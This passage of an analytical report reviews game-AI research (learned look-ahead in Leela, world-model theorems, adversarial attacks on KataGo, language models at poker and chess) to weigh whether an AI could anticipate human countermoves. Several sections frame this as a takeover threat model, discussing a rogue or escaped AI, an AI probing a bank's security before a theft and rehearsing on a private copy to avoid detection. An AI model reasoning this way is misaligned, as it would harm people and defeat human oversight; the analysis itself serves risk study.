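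Later networks have narrowed the gap in other ways. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network designed for playing strength rather than for copying Stockfish. The paper gives an example in which the network found a long king march from a famous game by Nigel Short.

### Paying for the search in advance

All these networks rely on *amortisation*, which means doing heavy computation during training and compressing the results into a policy that responds immediately.

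A network can copy the answers of a program that searches, as Ruoss's network and SearchBot's clone did, or learn from its own games, as DeepNash did. A network that learns from its own games, like the poker programs, encounters many countermoves during training before a person tries them. It can then reply well without working out during the game why the reply is good.

This preparation requires a simulator, a program that plays out the consequences of any action quickly and accurately. Straka and colleagues wrote one that can run 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor. At the game's normal speed, one second's worth of those turns would take almost 250 days. The preparation also takes many games. Ataraxos needed 163 million, far fewer than DeepNash, but a person playing ten games a day would take more than 44,000 years to play that many.

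Even a fast simulator may not be enough at first. An untrained Generals.io network almost never captures a distant base, so it gets almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore began with the two bases only two to six cells apart, where the network could win by accident, and moved them further apart as it improved.

Self-play also prepares a network only for the kinds of countermoves its copies try. A person may try something else, and people have found countermoves that even very strong Go programs were not prepared for. Sokota and colleagues expected their human opponents to play very differently from the network, so they trained the part that guesses hidden pieces with a method meant to help it handle unfamiliar positions. They conclude that their methods bring practical AI within reach for many problems where someone can build a "fast, accurate" simulator. For premise 3, this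 means that habits can work in new situations if training included enough similar ones, but that this kind of training is expensive or impossible where nobody can simulate the opponents.

### Looking ahead inside a network

A program with no search routine might still look ahead inside its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used a version that takes only the current board as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up that used the same version, notes that it plays as well as the original.

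In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the chess network Leela chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered each puzzle's position, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. While running Leela on the original puzzle, they replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. Then they measured how much less likely Leela was to choose the correct move.

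At layer 10, swapping the numbers for the square of White's *next* move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so this would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

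One connection in the network often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Removing only this connection, out of about 1.5 million such connections, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict White's next move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues present good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to, but the evidence comes from selected positions. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

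The experiment gives weaker evidence that Leela represents its opponent's countermove than that it represents its own follow-up. The squares of Black's reply mattered much less than the square of White's next move. The researchers suggest this is because the reply was usually obvious, or because hiding Black's best reply from the network doesn't make White's first move look any worse.

A network that looks ahead doesn't necessarily act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead breaks down in them or is overridden, and concludes that learned preferences override it. A network could therefore work out the right reply to a countermove and still play its habitual one.

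A network's depth may limit how far it can look ahead, because it computes each move in a fixed number of layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of equal size but different depth. Networks with 2 layers solved 55% of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81%, but 32 layers brought no further gain. This fits the idea that networks calculate step by step through their layers, though deeper networks could also do better for other reasons.

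Networks can hold useful information about an opponent without looking ahead. In the Generals.io network, Straka and colleagues found one component that seems to track where the enemy base might be. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, it pointed to the right block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This information concerns the current state of the game rather than the opponent's next move, and the researchers didn't establish that the network uses it to choose its actions.

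### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

These experiments examine one network at a time, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about every agent that is good enough at a wide range of tasks, whatever its design.

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with some probability *P*. The proof assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that it doesn't choose at random. People can give the agent goals that have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or that offer a choice between alternatives.

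The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

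√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps (*n* = 101) and does 90% as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1). If it can handle goals of 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02 even when it does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9).

To extract the estimate, the researchers give the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. They ask the agent to step left or right and then press the button 20 times. If it stepped left, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times, and if it stepped right, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times. For *r* = 5, stepping right has a 58% chance of success, so a perfect agent steps right. For *r* = 6, stepping left has a 61% chance, so it steps left. The researchers can infer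 the 30% from the switch at 6 out of 20, without looking inside the agent or watching the door.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which need not contain any such model. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be almost five times as large as the probability, so an agent could meet the conditions and still have no useful estimate of a countermove that people make one time in a thousand. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

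The theorem also requires an agent that can pursue many different goals. DeepNash has only one, winning at Stratego, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An AI assistant that carries out long and varied instructions is closer to what the theorem describes.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions. First, the agent may choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, the agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and still do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Second, the agent no longer needs to see the whole state.

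Even an agent that can observe little of the world must have a good model of it, which seems strange. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof still refer to the true state, even if the agent can't tell when it has achieved them. To choose well between "at most six" and "more than six", the agent has to know how often the door opens, whether or not it can see the door. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail. An agent that always sees the same grey fog could perform perfectly on every goal about the fog without knowing anything about what lies behind it.

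### Opponents as part of the environment

Neither paper models an opponent who adapts, so how the theorem applies to countermoves must be inferred from its assumptions. The main obstacle is that the theorem requires fixed probabilities, while adaptive opponents change their behaviour.

Sometimes a fuller description of the state removes this obstacle. Suppose a bank approves 60% of unusual transfers until it has noticed two frauds, and 5% afterwards. If the state leaves out the number of frauds noticed, the approval rate changes over time and the theorem doesn't apply. Including that number fixes the approval rate for each state, so the bank's way of adapting becomes part of a fixed environment, and a sufficiently capable agent would have to contain a model of it. If the agent can't see how many frauds the bank has noticed, Cifuentes's extension could still cover the case.

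But the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This condition fails if a bank never forgets a fraud or if people can shut the AI down for good, though it could hold if the bank relaxes after a quiet year. The theorem also doesn't cover people who invent new responses, such as a government that passes an emergency law, unless the description of the environment already includes those responses and how likely they are.

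The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds, so it can show what an AI that handles adaptive opponents would contain, but not whether an AI would handle them. This gives some support to premise 4 if "simulating" people only means having predictive information about them, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI must run a search when it acts.

### Three ways of not simulating

Someone who says that an AI "doesn't simulate" its opponents could mean that it has no search routine, that its network doesn't look ahead internally, or that it has no predictive information at all. Each claim needs a different test:

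| Claim | How to test it | DeepNash | Leela's network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no search routine | Read the program | True | True |
| It does not look ahead internally | Interfere with its internal numbers | Unknown | False in some puzzles |
| It has no predictive information | Try to extract predictions from its choices or internal numbers | False | False |

DeepNash's network predicts how likely it is to win. In one game, DeepNash had lost two valuable pieces, but many of its opponent's best pieces had been revealed while its own remained hidden. The network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and DeepNash won.

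A language model with no search routine may still look ahead internally, and one that reasons in writing before it acts may be carrying out a search in words. Even if a model did neither, sceptics would still need evidence that what it has learned about people from text is too poor to be useful against people who adapt.

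## What happens when people study an AI player and adapt to it?

A program can win 99% of its games and still lose every game to the one opponent in a hundred who has found its weakness. If that opponent explains the weakness to everyone else, the program's win rate soon drops. Most people who played DeepNash or the Generals.io network had to look for weaknesses by playing ordinary games. In Go, researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in the AI player.

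### Training an attacker

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play and combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure its search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for recent versions to play better than any human.

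Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. The attacker's search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The attacker started with a random network and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first played old versions that did not search, then moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

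The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a different attack.

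The second attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, which the attacker slowly surrounds from outside and captures. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---:|---:|
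| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

This attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It has a novice's ranking on a public Go server, and an amateur among the researchers beat it. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even beginners can beat the attacker.

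### Why nobody had noticed, and how a person copied the attack

Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it evaluate rings of stones poorly, and such rings are very rare in normal play. Self-play probably won't correct this, because a copy that rates rings as safe is unlikely to attack them.

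A person could learn the method once the attacker had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

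The method also worked on programs the attacker had never trained against. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against another program, Leela Zero, at 4,096 visits. The attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, though at a higher search setting. The attacker kept predicting the replies KataGo would make, while Pelrine understood the idea and could adjust it to a different opponent.

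### Why more search was not enough

Adding one turn of search to a Diplomacy network made it much harder for two experts to exploit. But the Go program KataGo lost even though it examined thousands of positions before each move. Its search relies on the network to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions where the search stops. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the search may detect the danger only when it reaches the capture.

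Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move when searching with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But after training against deeper search, the attacker set its traps further ahead, and the average distance between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

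These losses are consistent with Premise 4, under which simulation is necessary but not sufficient for anticipating countermoves. But they weaken the idea that explicit simulation is what lets a system cope with novelty. KataGo simulated far more than any human player could, but it misjudged the positions it simulated. An AI planning against people could make the same mistake if it were wrong about, say, when officials would cut the power.

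### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already tried one of these. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. This stopped the original attacker, but further training of the attacker produced versions that won again. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing.

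For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. But it still lost to new ones, including one that used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. A transformer can compare distant points directly, so the researchers trained one to play Go at the level of a top professional, but it also lost to the ring attack.

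| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
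| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Search helped more when combined with this training than it had alone. The new attacker's win rate against the nine-round defence fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. The last attacker in the nine-round series still won 42% at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against much shallower searches.

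The defences also made the attacks harder for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with one kind of ring, but succeeded on the third attempt with a larger ring, even at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo barely searched.

Narrower weaknesses have been easier to fix. The professional Ryan Li beat the transformer program with the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. KataGo's developers had fixed this by adding positions from the sequence to its training. Rings can take countless shapes, however, and training on some of them did not enable KataGo to handle the rest.

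The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it improved through self-play. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite for a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Programs trained to exploit frozen versions of its agent had less success the longer the agent had practised against itself. This may be because self-play can cover much more of a small game.

A newer design looks promising but has not been tested as hard. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated transformer layers with the usual kind. This lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, those games came from an attacker trained against KataGo rather than the new design, and earlier defences had also done well against old attackers before losing to new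 ones.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Before anyone trained attackers against Go programs, two companies let people try to beat their programs at video games. In *Dota 2*, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base in games of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned the game through self-play and chose its actions with a neural network, without search. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 characters.

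OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether clever strategies could beat it, as they could beat OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

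Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. One team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). This suggests that the team had found something it could repeat, but the totals don't show what it was or whether other teams could have copied it. GamesBeat reports that players played the program for an average of two and a half hours, and that only four teams won twice in a row.

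These results are impressive, but four days gave people little time to search for weaknesses. People had played with KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. All the public games together came to 10.7 years of play, which OpenAI Five's training system could generate in about 12 minutes. In a 2018 demonstration, a human team beat an earlier version in the third game after OpenAI let the audience pick bad characters for the program before it began.

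Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played the war game *StarCraft II*. In December 2018 it won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but DeepMind used a different version of the program, with its own strategy, in each game. According to COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros*, Wünsch studied footage beforehand and felt "extremely confident", but could not work out what the program would do. The Escapist reports that the players often spotted a weakness during a game but never faced that version again.

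Komincz won a later live game. AlphaStar tended to move its army as a single mass, and according to The Escapist, Komincz noticed this and exploited it by flying in a few units while the army was advancing. This is weak evidence about adaptation, because it was one game and AlphaStar had changed too. Players in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) pointed out that the losing version had to view the map through a movable camera, while the earlier ones could see all of it at once.

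DeepMind then trained AlphaStar in a league that included programs built only to exploit the others' weaknesses, according to *Take that, humans*. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that later in 2019 it reached the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players. About 135 players could still have been at that level or above.

Both programs are now seven years old, and researchers no longer have to wait for the public to find a weakness, because they can train an attacker to find one. Some newer programs have held up even when experts knew they faced a fixed strategy and had time to study it, as Ataraxos did in Stratego. But nobody has reported training an attacker against Ataraxos the way Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, so its weaknesses may just be harder for people to find.

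### What made the exploits possible

The people who beat Go programs played an opponent that stayed the same, could start a new game after every loss, and used a method that a computer had found. Defenders in a real conflict would have some of these advantages, depending on where the AI came from.

A company that still had a copy of an escaped AI would have better access than Wang and colleagues did. It could inspect the network as well as run it, and test the AI's responses to thousands of invented situations. Defenders facing an AI that someone else built, perhaps in secret, might have only records of what it had already done. Pelrine managed with records of successful attacks, but no such records would exist in a first conflict with a rogue AI.

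A large organisation could afford the computing. Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 days of processing on one graphics processor of a type released in 2017, so 100 of them could do it in about three weeks. That would be far too slow once a fast-moving takeover had begun, so it is important to look for weaknesses beforehand. The search also requires a simulator that shows what the AI would do in a real conflict. A Go simulator is exact, but no comparable program exists for a fight over data centres and governments.

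Repeated attempts are the hardest advantage to reproduce in a takeover. Pelrine could lose 20 games and win the next, while a government that loses control of its communications may not get a second try. But an AI that makes many small attempts, such as a series of thefts, gives defenders practice, which is how banks learn about fraud.

### If the AI changes between encounters

Updating an AI player can remove an advantage that people have found. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* concluded that the system needed more training and bug fixes, and it beat the world champions the following spring. Libratus repaired its weaknesses overnight during a poker match.

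Even an update that isn't aimed at an attack may disrupt it. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won nearly every game against the final version of KataGo, but by the end of its training it won only about 22% of games against a much earlier, weaker version. However, the ring weakness survived years of updates aimed directly at it. Changing the program disrupted particular attacks much more reliably than it fixed the underlying mistake.

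Computing requirements favour an AI that can see how it is being attacked. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program could update itself while someone is still looking for a weakness. None of their defences did this, so the attackers always adapted last.

People also seem to behave differently against an opponent that adapts. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) reanalysed 451 matches of rock-paper-scissors between people and programs. People kept to one pattern of play for longer against fixed programs than against adaptive ones, and longest against the most exploitable. Apparently they kept to a pattern while it was working, and no pattern worked for long against an adaptive program.

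Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, work out what this costs someone who practises a strategy before using it in earnest. Each practice game shows the player how well the strategy works, but it also shows the opponent what to repair. Suppose that the player wants a strategy with at least a probability *q* of winning the next game, and accepts a risk ε of choosing one that has already fallen below *q*. If the strategy starts at *q* + Δ, the number of practice games needed is roughly

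*q*(1 − *q*) / (εΔ²).

For *q* = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.24/0.002 = 120 games. Against an opponent known never to change, about 18 games would be enough, since ln(1/ε) replaces 1/ε. Both figures leave out constant factors. The strategy's advantage also has to last through the practice. If the opponent can reduce the player's chance of winning by much more than 0.2/120 (0.17 percentage points) per game, no method can meet both requirements. The player must also stop practising at a secret, random moment, or the opponent could predict when practice will end and make its repair just before the game that matters.

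These guarantees hold even against the worst possible opponent, and a slower or less attentive one would leave more time. The same calculation applies when the AI is practising. An AI that tests a bank's security before a larger theft learns which methods work, but each test gives the bank a chance to notice and change its defences. Rehearsing on a private copy of the bank's systems avoids this problem, just as Wang and colleagues avoided it by practising on a frozen copy of KataGo.

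## How well do general language models anticipate opponents?

The programs that beat experts at poker, Stratego and Go each practised a single game an enormous number of times. The sceptics' added claim is about general language models, which learn mainly from text and will attempt any game described to them. Cicero and DipLLM can't settle that claim, because Cicero relied on search and DipLLM trained on the results of search. Better evidence comes from models that nobody has modified for the game.

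None of the main tests used human opponents. The models played programs or other language models:

| Contest | Opponents | Could the opponents adapt? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | A near-equilibrium program | No | GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026); GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April to May 2026) |
| Chess, poker and Werewolf | Each other | Yes | Leading models of February 2026, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 |
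| Diplomacy with talking | Six copies of a small language model | Yes | Models of mid-2025, such as o3 and Kimi-K2 |
| Nuclear crises | Each other | Yes | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (early 2026) |

Language models may anticipate each other more easily than they anticipate people. Two models trained on much of the same text could have similar habits, so one might predict the other fairly well by working out what it would do in the other's place. This method could fail against a person, such as a fraud investigator.

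### Simulation in words

A language model writes its answer in pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. Before acting in a poker hand, it can write "If I bet, they will probably fold, but if I check, they may bluff" and then choose. That sentence compares possible futures, so if it influences the choice, it counts as explicit simulation, even though nobody gave the model a search routine. Many recent models write out long intermediate steps like this before they answer, which their developers call "reasoning".

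This makes the results hard to interpret. A win after pages of reasoning may show that a language model can simulate an opponent, but only if the model's written forecasts were roughly right and it acted on them. A model can also write a plausible reason for a move it would have made anyway. Such a win does not show that learned habit can cope with countermoves.

Comparing a model's play with and without written reasoning is one way to measure what the reasoning contributes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned through self-play and computes a near-equilibrium strategy during each hand. Most models played 5,000 hands. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost 178 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With reasoning off, it lost 575. A simple program that folded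 whenever it could lost 646, so without reasoning GPT-5.4 kept only about 15% of its advantage over that program. The difference between the two settings is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

Provost and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from thinking about what the opponent would do. The prompt asked for one or two sentences of explanation with every action, so the model could write a short forecast even with reasoning off. Longer reasoning might also have helped in ways unrelated to the opponent, such as reading the cards correctly or calculating odds. It was also slow. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting took an average of nearly eight minutes a hand, and the 5,000 hands cost $1,915.

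*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, tried the opposite change and gave a model a proper simulator. The language model reads a game's rules and some examples of play, then writes a program that lists the legal moves and computes the result of each. An ordinary search routine uses that program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The researchers had invented four of the ten games for the test. The model could evidently describe a game more reliably than it could play it. But the rules only specify what an opponent *may* do, so the search still depends on an assumption about how the opponent will choose.

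### Poker against an opponent that never adapts

General models have improved quickly at poker. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362 thousandths of a big blind per hand to GTO Wizard AI, about twice as much as a program that always folds. In tests from March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 308. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reported losses of 132 for GPT-5.5 and 170 for Claude Opus 4.7 in tests from April and May 2026. Strong professionals typically win about 50 against their usual opponents. Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, lost 194 to GTO Wizard AI, so the best general models now do about as well as Slumbot against it, without any special training for poker.

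Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands, for example by treating the ace of hearts and six of spades as two cards of one suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and wrote that it had a king and a queen with no pair. Such mistakes could lead a model to choose badly even if it predicted its opponent perfectly.

The models' betting can also reveal how strong their hands are. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to the reraise unless they had an excellent hand. Pluribus avoided this problem by balancing its play across all its possible hands. The language models seem to pick the best action for their current cards without accounting for what their betting patterns reveal. Provost and colleagues think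 this makes them highly exploitable.

GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so results against it can't show how exploitable the language models are. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die likewise never punishes someone who always plays rock. In poker, if bluffing and giving up are worth the same against an equilibrium strategy, a model that never bluffs loses nothing to GTO Wizard AI in that situation, but a person who spotted the habit would stop calling its bets. GPT-5.5 therefore lost 132 to an opponent that wasn't studying it, and a determined expert might win much more.

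The benchmark also does little to reward anticipation, because a near-equilibrium program has almost no habits for a model to exploit. The scores are therefore some evidence of general poker skill, but very little evidence of whether a language model can predict a particular person's countermove.

### Expert advice at the table

A model might have a lot of information about opponents but fail to use it. *PokerSkill* tests this idea with written guidance from experienced poker players. Before each decision, ordinary software identifies the model's type of hand, what the shared cards make possible, and what the betting so far implies. It then retrieves only the relevant advice from a library covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The software also tracks how much more betting the hand can justify, which usually leaves a short list of reasonable actions for the language model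 to choose from.

Each figure below is the average result against GTO Wizard AI in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with its standard error.

| Player | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| The guidance software with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

The guidance cut average losses by about half or more. The improvement is a little over two standard errors for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is reasonable evidence, but only about 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, which could be luck. The bottom row shows the results for the software without a language model. It took the first action on its list each time and did as well as the best unaided model. GPT-5.5 with guidance did better than either GPT-5.5 or the software alone, so the model's judgement contributed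 to the result.

Part of the guidance is about opponents. For instance, if an opponent calls two bets and then checks in the last betting round, the experts say this player probably doesn't have a very strong hand, since they would have raised earlier with one. Here the experts anticipated the opponent, and the model applied their advice. *PokerSkill* argues that the models have already learned such principles but struggle to pick the one that matters in a given hand. That may be right, but the software also read the cards correctly and removed many bad options. Because the experiment changed all of this at once, it can't show how much of the gain came from a better view of the opponent.

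### Poker with a record of the opponent

In the tests against GTO Wizard AI, the models began every hand afresh, so no player could learn from earlier hands how its opponent played. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker tournament that allows players to adapt. It ran on the platform of the same name, which Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the competition site Kaggle built for language models to play each other. Ten models played in sessions of 100 hands. Before each action, a model could read the complete record of the session so far, including its opponent's private cards from every earlier hand. Real poker players see those cards only if a hand goes to the end, so the models could see more easily than usual when their opponents had bluffed.

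The researchers worked with professional players to write instructions for each model to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Every pair of models played each 100-hand sequence twice, swapping cards the second time, so that neither benefited much from better cards. That came to 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total.

GPT-5.2 won an average of 466 thousandths of a big blind per hand, ahead of o3 with 297 and Grok 4 with 271. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 949. These figures only compare the models with one another, because every chip one model wins comes from another. GPT-5 mini's losses alone were enough to give the other nine an average gain of about 105. GPT-5.2 also had the highest rating in Vals AI's *poker agent* test, where 17 models played at a ten-seat table.

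A model that studied the record could have found large differences between opponents. When an opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. After ten such raises, a typical opponent would have seen Gemini 3 Pro fold four times and GPT-5.2 about once. That is early enough in a 100-hand session to start raising more often against Gemini.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report how often each model folded, called and raised over the whole tournament, but not how its play changed during a session or from one opponent to another. The published results therefore don't show whether the models adapted, though they had the chance to. Comparing early hands with late ones might not show this either, because if both players learn about each other, their gains can cancel out. Hiding the record from one player, as researchers did with AlphaExploitem, would reveal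 more.

One result hints that adaptation was limited. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time when it opened the betting, and most opponents exploited this heavily. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, the model that folded most often. Gemini 3 Pro could see from the record that GPT-5 mini was raising with almost anything, and the natural response is to fold less. Gemini may have done so and lost for another reason, because its 44% fold rate is an average over all its opponents.

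An aggressive model can win a lot from weak players without anticipating or responding to what they do. When an opponent raised, for example, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, far more than any other model. This worked well against GPT-5 mini, which Grok 4 beat in 90% of matches, but Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

### Chess after the opening

Chess better shows what happens when a game moves beyond previously recorded play, because its openings are so well documented. Game Arena's chess tournament had eleven models, and each pair played 40 games. A model received the current position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it made an illegal move, it had three more tries before it lost the game.

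The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate each side's chances after every move, to find out where games were won. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones gradually built up an advantage in the middle of the game. The differences in strength were large. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first, was rated 392 points above GPT-5.2, which implies that it would score about 91% in games against GPT-5.2.

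Illegal moves followed a similar pattern. The Gemini models made fewer than one illegal or unreadable move per five games. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually made more than five per game and often more than ten. Only about 10–20% of the weaker models' errors came in the first half of a game. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

This pattern fits premise 3. The models cope while many recorded games resemble theirs, and the weaker ones fail once few or no recorded games are similar. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also suspect that memorised openings explain part of the pattern. But a gap in strength would tend to appear late anyway, because both players start from a level position and small mistakes take time to add up. Later positions can also be harder to keep track of, because the pieces have moved far from where they started. A player who forgets that their own king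 is in check has lost track of the board, which is a more basic problem than failing to foresee a countermove.

A variant of the tournament started each game from one of 20 popular openings, because the models had all favoured the Sicilian Defence when choosing their own. The ranking barely changed, so the leaders' success did not depend on that one opening. But the models' training data probably covered these openings too. Starting from unfamiliar but balanced positions would be a stronger test, because the models would have to play without recorded games to draw on from the first move.

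### Opponents who talk

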